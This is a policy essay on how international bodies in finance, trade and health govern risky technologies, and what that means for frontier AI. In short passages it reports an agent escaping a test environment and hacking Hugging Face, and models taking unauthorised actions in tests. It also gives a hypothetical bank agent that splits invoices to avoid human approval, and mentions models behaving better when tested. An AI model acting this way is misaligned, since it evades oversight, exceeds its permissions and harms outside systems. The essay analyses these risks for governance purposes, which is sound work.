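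In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require anyone selling listed DNA sequences in the EU to verify the customer and the intended use, wherever the seller is based. A bill introduced in the US Congress would also make screening compulsory. Conditions on market access should work better for DNA than for AI, because DNA is shipped physically and a regulator can place test orders. They will work less well as laboratories buy desktop machines that make DNA, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

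### Too many rules or too few

Modified crops fell under so many rules that governments could choose between them. For made-to-order DNA, three sets of binding obligations require similar action, but hardly any government has acted on them. The number of regimes seems to matter less than whether the governments concerned want the same outcome and whether each has an office responsible for achieving it. Europe and America wanted different things from modified crops. Almost everyone wants to prevent smallpox from being sent by post, but in most countries no official is responsible for checking DNA orders.

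AI is likely to have both problems. Where companies sell it abroad in ordinary products, governments will disagree about acceptable risk, and exporters will look for the forum that suits them. For rarer dangers, such as a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, existing treaties may well apply but go unenforced. A new body would not remove either problem by itself, though whether it would do better than many old ones is a wider question.

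The Codex guideline is somewhat encouraging, because governments can agree on how to test a product much more easily than on whether to allow it. But it may have been less useful because it came late. By 2003, American farmers had been planting modified crops for seven years, European governments had been blocking new ones for nearly five, and each side had built laws and industries around its position. Governments that want common tests for AI would do better to agree on them before their companies and voters have as much to defend.

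## Crypto-assets under finance rules

Finance regulators took more than ten years to agree on rules for crypto-assets, even though they already had standing bodies and the technology involved money, their own subject. By comparison, governments agreed on a common test for genetically modified crops seven years after farmers began planting them on a large scale.

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people can send each other directly because a network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. Rules written for banks make a licensed firm responsible for each payment, but people can send Bitcoin without using such a firm.

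Bitcoin began in January 2009. FATF extended its recommendations to crypto businesses in October 2018 and adopted the detailed rules in June 2019. The total value of crypto-assets rose from less than $20bn at the start of 2017 to around $800bn a year later. FATF changed its recommendations within a year of that boom, so it was faster than the ten-year gap after Bitcoin's launch suggests.

### Rules for the firms in the middle

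FATF's rules apply to companies, such as exchanges, that swap crypto-assets for ordinary money or for one another, and to companies that transfer or store them for customers. A country must license or register these companies, and they must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, much as banks do. A country may instead ban the companies. In the latest survey by FATF (2026), 33 of 144 countries had banned them, at least in part.

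FATF also extended the Travel Rule, which banks already followed for wire transfers, to crypto-assets. Suppose a woman in Lisbon sends $5,000 of Bitcoin from her exchange to her brother's account at an exchange in Seoul. The blockchain shows the amount and two strings of characters, but no names. Her exchange must therefore immediately send his exchange both names and some further details about her through a separate secure channel. Both exchanges keep the information, and the police can ask either of them for it.

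The rule works fully only if both exchanges follow it. Say that countries enforcing the rule host 80 per cent of the exchange business, and that customers pay each other at random:

- Both exchanges follow the rule: 80% × 80% = 64% of payments
- Only one does: 2 × 80% × 20% = 32%
- Neither does: 20% × 20% = 4%

Countries were slow to pass Travel Rule laws at first, then passed them quickly. In FATF's surveys, 35 countries had such a law in 2023, 65 in 2024, 85 in 2025 and 91 in 2026. FATF reports the latest figure as 83 per cent, counting only the 109 countries that answered the question. The figure is 44 per cent of FATF's whole network of 205 members, 58 of which did not reply to the survey. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had never taken supervisory action against a company over the rule.

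FATF's evaluators judge countries more strictly than governments judge themselves. In the survey, 124 of 145 countries said they had assessed the risks of crypto-assets, but evaluators were broadly satisfied with how countries assessed and acted on those risks in only 48 of 149. By April 2026 the evaluators had graded those 149 countries on the crypto rules as a whole and found one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. About 35 per cent were in the top two grades, up from roughly a quarter in 2022. These grades feed into the evaluations that can put a country on the grey list.

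Counting countries probably understates the Travel Rule's coverage, because the crypto business is concentrated. FATF's members and the other countries with large crypto sectors account for about 97 per cent of the market, and most of them say they have passed the rule.

The Bahamas is the only fully compliant country. It received its grade in 2022, the year FTX, a giant exchange based there, collapsed owing its customers billions of dollars. The grade may well have been correct, because FATF grades controls on dirty money and does not check whether an exchange keeps its customers' money safe.

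### Payments without a firm

People can also keep crypto-assets in software on their own phones, which regulators call an unhosted wallet. If two people pay each other this way, no company has to check either of them. Of the 66 countries that rated the risk of such payments, 58 called it high. Nobody knows how common the payments are, because estimates from blockchain analysis companies differ too much for FATF to publish a figure.

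Decentralised finance, which is software that runs on a blockchain and lends or swaps tokens automatically, is harder still to govern. FATF's standards apply if somebody controls the software, even if that person is hard to find, but not if nobody does. In 2026, 132 of 142 countries had not identified any arrangement on their territory that the standards covered, and only two countries had licensed one.

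Some exchanges are easy to identify but operate from countries with weak rules. According to FATF, some tell customers in stricter countries how to disguise their location. Others pose as an ordinary customer of a licensed exchange and run their own clients' trades through that account. More than a third of the countries with licensing rules now require licences from at least some foreign exchanges that serve their residents. If an exchange ignores this requirement, governments can have its app removed from app stores, cut it off from domestic banks or prosecute the people who run it.

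Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Cambodia, shows how much money a determined business could still launder. American authorities found that it had laundered at least $4bn between August 2021 and January 2025, including the proceeds of online scams and North Korean thefts. FATF's network had rated Cambodia non-compliant on the crypto rules in 2021, but FATF took the country off its grey list in February 2023, while the laundering continued.

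Private firms had some power over Huione. One company that issues stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, froze more than $29m in a wallet linked to the group. Huione then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. In October 2025 the United States barred American banks from handling business for the group. This kind of remedy is much older than freezing tokens and harder to design around.

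### Stablecoins and banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a framework in July 2023, fourteen and a half years after Bitcoin's launch, with one set of recommendations for crypto-assets generally and another for stablecoins used across many countries. Its principle is "same activity, same risk, same regulation", so a company that takes deposits or lends should face similar rules whether or not it uses a blockchain.

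Two years later, a peer review, FSB (2025), found that only 11 of 28 jurisdictions had finished their rules for crypto-assets and 5 of 29 had finished theirs for stablecoins. The United States, the most important of them, appears only in the stablecoin count, among those with a proposal. Few of the finished rules fully matched the recommendations. Some lacked capital requirements or a plan for what happens if an issuer fails. The review measured progress in writing rules and did not assess whether the rules worked.

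Britain's full regime for crypto firms will start on 25 October 2027, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). That is more than four years after the FSB's framework and almost 19 years after Bitcoin's launch. Australia's new law takes effect on 8 April 2027, and existing companies have another six months to apply for a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ASIC Releases Long-awaited Consultation On Proposed Standards And Guidance* (2026). The EU adopted its own crypto law a few weeks before the FSB finished its framework.

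The FSB returned to stablecoins in October 2026, in a note to the G20. Swissinfo's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026) reports that stablecoins were worth about $300bn in the middle of the year, with 99 per cent of that value tied to the dollar. An issuer does not know who holds its coins or where the holders live, so it cannot tell where they will ask for their money back. The FSB therefore doubts that any country can deal with the risks alone.

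One of those risks arises when a company issues the same coin in several countries. Suppose it has issued $5bn through a European arm and $15bn through an American one, and each arm holds matching reserves. The coins are identical, so holders can redeem them wherever the terms are best. If holders panic and take $8bn of coins to the European arm, it will be $3bn short. It would need money from the American arm just when American regulators want to keep that money for American customers.

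The FSB proposed closer monitoring, more information sharing and more help for countries implementing the 2023 recommendations, according to Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. These proposals are modest, but new recommendations would be of little use while most countries haven't adopted the existing ones.

The Basel Committee had the simplest job, since it only had to decide how much capital a bank needs if it holds crypto-assets itself. It agreed a standard in December 2022. Tokens that represent ordinary assets such as bonds, and stablecoins with good reserves, can get much the same treatment as the ordinary assets. Others, including Bitcoin, can carry a risk weight of up to 1,250 per cent, according to Basis Desk's *Basel Committee Crypto Bank Capital Rules Explained* (2026). For holdings of $100m:

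- Loan to an unrated company: $100m × 100% × 8% = $8m of capital
- Bitcoin at the highest weight: $100m × 1,250% × 8% = $100m of capital

A bank would have to pay for any Bitcoin it held entirely with its owners' money, so few banks would want to hold much. This requirement seems reasonable for an asset that can halve in value within months.

The Committee also denied the favourable treatment to anything on a permissionless blockchain, meaning one that anybody can help to run. The ICBA, which lobbies for small American banks, supported this because it thought some of the risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated at present" (ICBA 2024). But banks normally need no capital against credit losses on American government debt, while the same debt issued as a token on a permissionless blockchain such as Ethereum could need capital equal to its full value. This is hard to reconcile with the FSB's principle,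 because only the technology differs.

The standard is still changing. The Committee's oversight group postponed it by a year, to January 2026, so that all members could implement it fully and consistently, Markets Media reported. The Basel Committee (2024) then tightened the conditions for stablecoins. In November 2025, weeks before the new start date, the Committee decided to speed up a review of parts of the standard because the crypto market had changed. It expects to give an update by the end of 2026, four years after it agreed the original text.

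### Which AI activities pass through a firm

Finance regulators reached crypto-assets through companies that relied on the banking system. An exchange that takes customers' dollars needs a bank account, and its bank can be fined for serving it carelessly. Regulators mostly wrote reports about crypto-asset use that involved no such company.

Regulators can check AI more easily than crypto-assets at the point of creation. Anybody can create a token on a laptop, and nobody knows for certain who created Bitcoin. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and the developer is usually a well-known company. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud supplier can run checks, as an exchange does for crypto-assets.

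A reseller could rent chips from a cloud supplier under its own name and pass them on to a laboratory that the supplier would have refused, much as unlicensed exchanges trade through accounts at licensed ones. A rule for cloud suppliers would therefore have to cover their customers' customers. It would still not reach some laboratories, which own their data centres and don't need a cloud supplier.

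Chip suppliers could put pressure on cloud companies and laboratories, as banks do on crypto exchanges, because neither can grow without new chips. But a chip maker may never hear from a buyer again after delivery, whereas a bank sees its customer's payments every day.

Regulators can also reach people who use a model through its developer's website or app. The developer receives every request and can block a user more easily than an exchange can trace a payment. Governments could ask app stores to remove an AI app, as they already do with unlicensed exchanges, but people might still use the service through a web browser.

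Open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, resemble unhosted wallets because people can run them on their own computers, with no supplier who could refuse a request. FATF warned in July that criminals could run such models on their own chips to avoid the safeguards of commercial services and automate scams and attacks on crypto businesses. Websites that host the files can remove them, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

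This gap is probably more serious for AI than for crypto-assets. A thief who steals Bitcoin usually wants ordinary money and needs an exchange or broker to get it. The blockchain also keeps a permanent public record, so investigators can trace the coins years later. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write malicious software never has to go back to a regulated company and leaves no public record of having used it. An issuer can often freeze a stablecoin after selling it, but a developer cannot switch off a model on somebody else's computer.

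A rule that relies on intermediaries would therefore have to take effect before a developer publishes a model, for instance by requiring tests during training and again before release. That makes the slowness of the crypto rules more worrying. If an international AI standard took as long after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as FATF's rules took after Bitcoin's, it would arrive in 2033. FATF could still apply its rules to people who had bought Bitcoin in 2010, because they would need an exchange to sell it, but people who had downloaded a model before 2033 would have no similar reason to return to an intermediary.

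## What finance, trade and health bodies now do about AI

International finance bodies have been much quicker with AI than they were with crypto-assets. The FSB finished its recommended practices for financial firms that use AI on 15 October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched, while its crypto framework came more than 14 years after Bitcoin. The FSB also had an easier job with AI. Banks are licensed firms that have long used simpler kinds of AI, so their supervisors can already ask how they run it.

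### What the FSB asks of a bank

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The Financial Stability Board's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contains 12 practices, four of which concern the whole firm. Under these four, the bank's directors decide whether agents suit the business and how much risk to accept, and make clear who is responsible for the agents. The bank also trains its staff to keep up with the technology.

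Six more practices apply to the agent. Staff work out how much damage it could do, choose a suitable model, check the data, test the agent before and after deployment, consider whether anyone can explain its decisions, and decide when a person must step in. The last two practices cover cyberattacks and outside suppliers, including what the bank would do if it lost access to the model. A bank that had built its agent on one of the Anthropic models disabled in June would have needed a replacement at short notice.

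Human oversight is probably the hardest of these to get right. Say the agent pays 10,000 invoices a day, of which 2 per cent are above $50,000 and 20 per cent above $5,000, and a clerk needs three minutes to check one:

- Approval above $50,000: 200 × 3 minutes = 10 hours of work a day
- Approval above $5,000: 2,000 × 3 minutes = 100 hours of work a day

The bank needs one or two clerks for the higher limit and about 13 for the lower one, so it will be tempted to choose the higher. But an agent told to pay on time might then split a $60,000 invoice into two $30,000 payments, which no clerk would see.

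The FSB changed its advice on AI agents between the draft and the final version. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft already called for limits on what agents may do and human approval of large transactions, but it also suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea in October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now advises firms to set clear triggers for human approval and to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is better advice, because a bank can't rely on an agent to know that splitting an invoice breaks the rules or to worry about being caught, as a clerk usually would.

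According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report also warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, so a test it passed months earlier may mean little. In a Cambridge survey, 52 per cent of financial firms said they were already using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots.

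None of this is binding. The FSB describes the practices as a menu and says they are not an international standard. It says large banks should do more than small ones, and that banks should do more for an agent that moves money than for one that summarises meetings. The GFMA (2026), which lobbies for large financial firms, welcomed the draft. Bank supervisors often use this kind of advice even though it is not binding. Skadden, a law firm, expects the practices to influence them, and its guide, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), tells clients to compare their own controls with the list.

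Nobody has yet counted who follows the FSB's practices. When the FSB does, the count will probably overstate its influence, since many banks will comply because their own supervisors asked first. Authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada had already published their own views on how banks should manage AI.

### The FSB's warning about frontier models

The Financial Stability Board's practices concern firms that use AI. The board said in June that it had not developed them to deal with the recent risks from frontier models. Those risks had become more pressing in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced coding and cybersecurity abilities, but did not release it to the public.

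On 31 August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and runs the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers about frontier AI models. He was most immediately worried about cyberattacks, which these models could make faster, cheaper and more numerous. Many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could disrupt a large part of the financial system. Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild their most important systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

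Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares this risk with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite a financial institution's data. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money. Martin reports that software companies are issuing more security fixes, but that so far nobody has seen criminals exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a wide scale.

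In the letter, Bailey also warned that AI shares were expensive, that investors were borrowing more to buy shares, and that AI companies and cloud providers increasingly owned stakes in each other, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Finance officials have the powers to deal with much of this themselves, for instance by limiting how much banks lend to hedge funds.

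These bodies have few powers over AI models. In a letter reported in Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026), Bailey wrote that many countries lack procedures for developing, releasing and deploying frontier AI, and that safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets this as a call to move safety controls "further upstream", from banks to the companies that build the models. But the letter went mostly to the heads of treasuries and central banks, and the FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". AI is among the FSB's priorities for 2027, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the FSB will publish its work programme early that year.

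### AI at the WTO

Trade officials deal with AI mostly when a national rule might keep a foreign product out. The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021, more than two years before it adopted the law. WTO members can raise concerns about one another's drafts in the committee on technical barriers to trade, and they settle or drop most of these concerns without a formal dispute. Members notified more than 4,000 product rules in 2024, and only a very small share concerned AI.

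According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, members' bans, quotas and licensing requirements on goods that AI depends on, such as chips, rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, mostly in richer countries. Some of these measures have a security purpose, and others simply protect a local industry.

The same report projected that AI could raise the value of world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040. Such projections depend heavily on assumptions about productivity. In *Trading with Intelligence*, published ten months earlier, the WTO estimated that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to trade growth in an optimistic case and just under 7 in a cautious one. Both reports are mainly about how to spread the benefits of AI and keep rules compatible.

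International standards may give trade law more influence over AI than either report does. In 2023 the standards organisations ISO and IEC published a standard on how organisations should manage their AI. WTO law favours product rules that follow international standards, so a government that relied on this one would be in a fairly strong position in a dispute. But the standard covers management, such as who is responsible and how the organisation reviews its risks, so a government that wanted to test whether models could help build weapons would find little in it to support those tests in a dispute.

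### AI in medicine

The WHO addressed AI developers more directly than the FSB did. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general models that can handle text, images and other data, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and hospitals. It advises governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for use in health care, and to require independent audits after release if many people use them. It advises developers to involve doctors and patients from the earliest stages of design.

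The guidance has no legal force, and few countries have done much to follow it. In November 2025 the WHO's European office published a survey of 50 countries. Of these, 32 already used AI to help with diagnosis, but only four had standards on who is liable when AI harms a patient, and only four had a national strategy for AI in health.

National regulators of medical devices have much more power than the WHO, because a company can't legally sell a device without meeting their rules. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Regulators from the main markets also meet in an international forum, which in January 2025 published ten principles for developing such devices. Like international banking standards, these principles are soft law, but the regulators who agree on them can apply them in their own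 countries.

These regulators have found a way to deal with software that changes. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates along with its device, and if the American regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. This works for a company that trains its own model to find tumours, but less well for one that builds its device on another company's frontier model, because that company may replace the model at any time.

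Health regulators have limited control over AI because medical device law generally depends on what the maker says a product is for. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and that its new health service was not for diagnosis or treatment. A scanner that a few hundred hospitals use may therefore need authorisation while a chatbot that answers millions of health questions does not.

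### Before a bank or hospital is involved

A company may spend months training a frontier model, then use it internally, test it further and release it. Regulators have a reason to ask questions only after that, when a bank or device maker they oversee builds something on the model.

Harm can come well before then. CNA reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Martin, tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute have led to models taking unauthorised action against outside systems. No bank, hospital or importer needed to be involved. If a company keeps a model for its own use, the finance, trade and health bodies may never come across it.

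Some national and regional laws cover part of this stage. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. But the law generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that nobody offers in Europe. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. These laws bind many of the leading companies, but each covers only one market.

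*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) set out eight functions that international bodies could perform for AI. A few new bodies have since taken on parts of this list. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some 30 governments, summarises the evidence on risks, and the UN has set up a 40-member scientific panel. The G7 wrote a voluntary code for developers in 2023, and companies can report through the OECD on how they follow it. The table shows who performs each function in late 2026 and whether their work covers frontier models before release.

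| Function | Who performs it in late 2026 | Before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | Developers, universities, national AI institutes | Yes, where developers give access |
| Build agreement on risks | International AI Safety Report, UN panel; FSB and WHO in their own fields | Partly, mostly from published evidence |
| Develop frontier AI | Companies, mainly American and Chinese | No international body takes part |
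| Share access to AI | Companies, on their own terms | No |
| Set safety standards | FSB, WHO, device regulators, ISO and IEC; G7 and EU for general models | G7 and EU only |
| Help states apply standards | FSB, WHO, device regulators' forum | Very little |
| Monitor compliance | Bank supervisors, device regulators; EU for general models | EU, in part |
| Control inputs such as chips | The United States and a few allies | Yes, by limiting who can train models |

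Some organization now works on almost every governance function, which is a change since 2023. But the bodies with the most monitoring experience, such as bank supervisors, monitor the buyers of AI rather than its developers. No international body can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

### One body or many

In their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex for AI, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick compare AI to electricity. Nobody expects one international organisation to govern every use of electricity, and they think that AI, too, needs many bodies, each competent in its own field. The FSB's work supports this view. It revised its advice on agents in four months, with help from officials who know how payments work. A general AI organisation would have had to hire such people, along with experts in other fields, such as radiologists.

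Having many bodies also limits the damage when a government leaves one. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve still chaired the FSB committee responsible for the AI practices, and the United States wanted them finished for its G20 presidency. If a single organisation had covered AI in both banks and hospitals, leaving it would have ended American cooperation on both.

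Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked at the history of other regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) and found good arguments for and against a central body. A central body would be more efficient. Suppose a small country has three officials who understand AI, and ten organisations each hold four weeks of meetings a year on the subject. Attending them all would take 40 weeks, nearly a full year's work for one of the three, not counting time to read documents. A central body could also have more authority, because governments and companies would find it harder to ignore, and it could stop different organisations from making conflicting rules.

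Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a central body for AI may be slow to set up, slow to act and brittle when circumstances change. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that most do. They think a badly designed central body, once locked in, could be worse than none. The WTO illustrates this risk, since one member has kept its court of appeal from working for seven years.

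Forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, is usually treated as a reason to centralise governance. In the 1980s the United States, dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property organisation, moved the subject into trade talks, where it won much stronger patent rules. A single AI body would make this harder. But states can also use another forum to get around a blocked one, as some WTO members did when they set up their own arbitration for appeals, so Cihon, Maas and Kemp do not see forum shopping as purely harmful.

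Supporters of a central body have a good answer to the comparison with electricity, which is that the agent that attacked Hugging Face was more like a nuclear reactor than a faulty appliance. Most of electricity's dangers arise where people use it, so wiring rules and appliance standards deal with them. But an accident at a reactor can harm people who never bought its electricity, and states created an international agency whose inspectors and safety standards apply at the source.

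Supporters of dividing governance among many bodies can reply that existing bodies already have authority they could use to influence developers. If supervisors in all 24 member jurisdictions of the Financial Stability Board told banks to ask for the same safety tests before buying a model, a developer could run the tests once and show the results to thousands of customers. This would be worth doing with or without a central body, but it would work only for models on sale, and only while developers wanted banks' business enough to meet their requests.

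The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cihon, Maas and Kemp saw the most promise in a central body that covers a coherent set of issues, and the training, internal use and release of frontier models form such a set. Only a few companies build these models, and the safety questions are much the same whether the customer is a bank or a hospital. Klein and Patrick's principle also supports such a body, because no international body is yet competent in this field. A body that covered only this stage would be narrower than many proposed international AI organisations, and would leave banks to their supervisors and scanners to the device regulators. However, it would need access to the companies' laboratories, which the FSB, WTO and WHO have never had to negotiate.

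## What the designs depend on, and whether advanced AI supplies it

The designs used in finance, trade and health have tended to work where five conditions held. Powerful states gained from the rules. Outsiders could see whether a country complied. Countries had regulators who could apply the rules at home. The regulated activity or product changed slowly enough for the rules to keep up. Finally, someone could withhold something a rule-breaker needed, as a New York bank can withhold dollar payments.

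| Condition | Bank | Traded product | Pathogen | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong states gain from the rule | Yes, since bank failures spread abroad | Yes, since exporters want open markets | Mostly, but the country that reports bears the cost | Partly: both leading powers fear accidents and both want the lead |
| Outsiders can see compliance | Mostly, from published ratios | Yes | Partly, once people fall ill | Size of training, roughly; abilities, hardly at all |
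| National regulators exist | Yes, and they can close a bank | Yes | Yes, though many lack money | In a few countries, mostly with limited powers |
| It changes slowly enough | Mostly | Mostly | No, but laboratories can track it | No |
| Someone holds a lever | Supervisors and big financial centres | The importing country | Weakly, through aid and vaccines | The United States and a few allies, through chips |

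Banks meet the five conditions best, yet they still caused the 2008 crisis, so meeting all five does not guarantee that a regime will work. Health rules do some good even with little means of enforcement. But a frontier model falls short on all five conditions.

### Rivalry and military value

The United States and China would both suffer if a model escaped its developer's control or helped terrorists make a pathogen, so each has reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. But each also wants better models than the other, partly for its armed forces. At the UN Security Council in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own institutions and share good practice. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for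 global safety rules* (2026).

China has sat on the Basel Committee and the FSB since 2009, through a trade war and several rounds of chip controls, which suggests that this rivalry doesn't rule out a regime. Cooperation has probably lasted because neither country loses anything when the other's banks hold more capital. American lenders are safer if Chinese banks are safe, and a capital ratio doesn't help a rival build a weapon. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI, because an engineer who explains how her laboratory keeps a model under control may also have to explain how the model works.

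Nuclear safety raised the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because each risked exposing secrets while explaining it.

Governments can agree on limits to a technology with military value, but these agreements tend to be promises that nobody can check. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even with a written commitment, neither government could check the other's compliance, because it could not see inside the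 other's command posts.

### What an outsider can see

A foreign government can learn something about the size of a training run from chip sales, power use and satellite pictures of data centres, though a company can hide part of the run by spreading the work over several sites. The government needs records or a person inside to learn whether the company ran its safety tests. The model's capabilities are the hardest to establish, because the company itself may not know them.

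The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July, thinks most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the newest models (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. If a model behaves better when tested, an honest company could unknowingly report a wrong result.

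Arms negotiators faced a similar problem and worked around it by limiting only the weapons they could observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, because each side's satellites could count the other's silos but not the warheads inside. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads rose by thousands while the number of launchers stayed within the limit.

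Developers could get around a cap on training compute in the same way. They could improve their algorithms, or let a finished model work longer on each problem, and get a more capable system with the same training compute. The cap might still be worth having, since the 1972 freeze did slow one part of the arms race and got the two sides used to counting each other's weapons. But negotiators would have to expect developers to shift their effort to whatever the cap didn't cover, and would have to revisit the agreement often.

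### Regulators and the calendar

China's regulator has more formal power over AI releases than anyone in the US federal government has under ordinary law. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment first, although the rules are as much about political content as about dangerous abilities. Several other governments have set up AI institutes that test models but mostly can't order a company to do anything. China was not a founding member of the institutes' international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on shared methods.

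Most countries have no AI regulator, but this matters less than it seems. Only a dozen countries took part in the first Basel accord, because they were home to the banks it needed to cover. Similarly, a rule on developing frontier models needs regulators where the developers are, while other countries need officials who can oversee how people use the models.

The speed of AI development is a worse problem. If the computing used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, and governments take three years to agree on a threshold and put it into law, the largest runs will by then be 64 times bigger than when the talks began. Something like this happened to the EU, whose negotiators settled in late 2023 on 10²⁵ calculations as the threshold for the most powerful models. When the duties took effect in August 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold.

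To keep up with change, some regimes put the rules that change slowly in a treaty and the ones that change quickly in an annex. The flu virus changes constantly, so the WHO meets experts twice a year to choose the strains for the next vaccine, and no parliament has to approve the choice. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. An AI agreement could put its thresholds and tests in an annex.

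This would help with the numbers but not with the evidence behind them. Flu laboratories know what to look for each year, whereas the next model's dangerous ability may be one that nobody has a test for. The UN panel said in its press release that governments need evidence to act, but once the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on it" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The panel finished its preliminary report in three months, but a panel that only has to describe a problem can work much faster than governments that have to agree on a remedy.

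### Two countries and a few companies

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to estimates that the UN panel cites. Companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover about 90 per cent of that computing power, a far larger share than two governments could cover in banking or farming, and there would be few companies to inspect.

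The same concentration makes an agreement fragile. When the United States left the WHO, more than 190 members carried on. If it left a two-country AI agreement, the agreement would end, and other countries could do little to punish either party for leaving.

The United States and China each have some hold over the other. The United States and its allies control the best chips, while China controls much of the supply of minerals such as gallium and germanium. China's suspension of its ban on exporting these minerals to the United States was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But both countries already use these controls in their trade dispute. A penalty works best when the target knows what would end it, and a government denied chips for several reasons may see little point in addressing just one.

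Washington's leverage over chips may also be weakening. A journalist at a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference cited a Reuters report that some 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). If that is right, China is willing to go without some of the chips that Washington might threaten to withhold.

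Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall call AI governance "primarily a public-private problem" in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), because every government faces a technology that private companies developed with little public oversight. This is a good reason for Washington and Beijing each to oversee its own companies, and perhaps to compare methods, but a weaker reason to expect an agreement between them, since a government that knows more about its companies can also use them better against a rival.

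### Exchange, coordination and restraint

States cooperate for different reasons, and a design that suits one kind of problem can be useless for another. In an exchange, each side gives the other something it wants, as Brazil and Japan do when they lower tariffs on cars and beef. In coordination, all sides gain from making the same choice and care less about which choice it is, as with the shape of a shipping container. In restraint, each side refrains from something it would like to do, on condition that the others refrain too.

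Coordination needs the least enforcement, because a country that departs from a common standard mostly inconveniences itself. Exchange needs more, but the injured side can usually take back what it gave. Restraint needs the most, because a country that secretly breaks its promise gains an advantage, and the victim may not be able to recover.

Access to models, chips and training for officials is a matter of exchange. Common test methods, formats for incident reports and acceptance of each other's certificates are mostly matters of coordination, though companies will fight over whose standard is adopted. Fraud by criminals who use AI falls between exchange and coordination, since governments want the same thing and need each other's evidence. The gravest risks call for restraint. They come from training a model that its developer may not be able to control, releasing one that could help make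 a pathogen, or rushing to do either because a rival might get there first.

How difficult restraint would be depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose that holding back together is worth 3 to each country and racing together is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 5, and the one left behind gets 0. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and each country races whatever the other does. Now suppose that racing also brings some chance of an accident that costs both countries 20:

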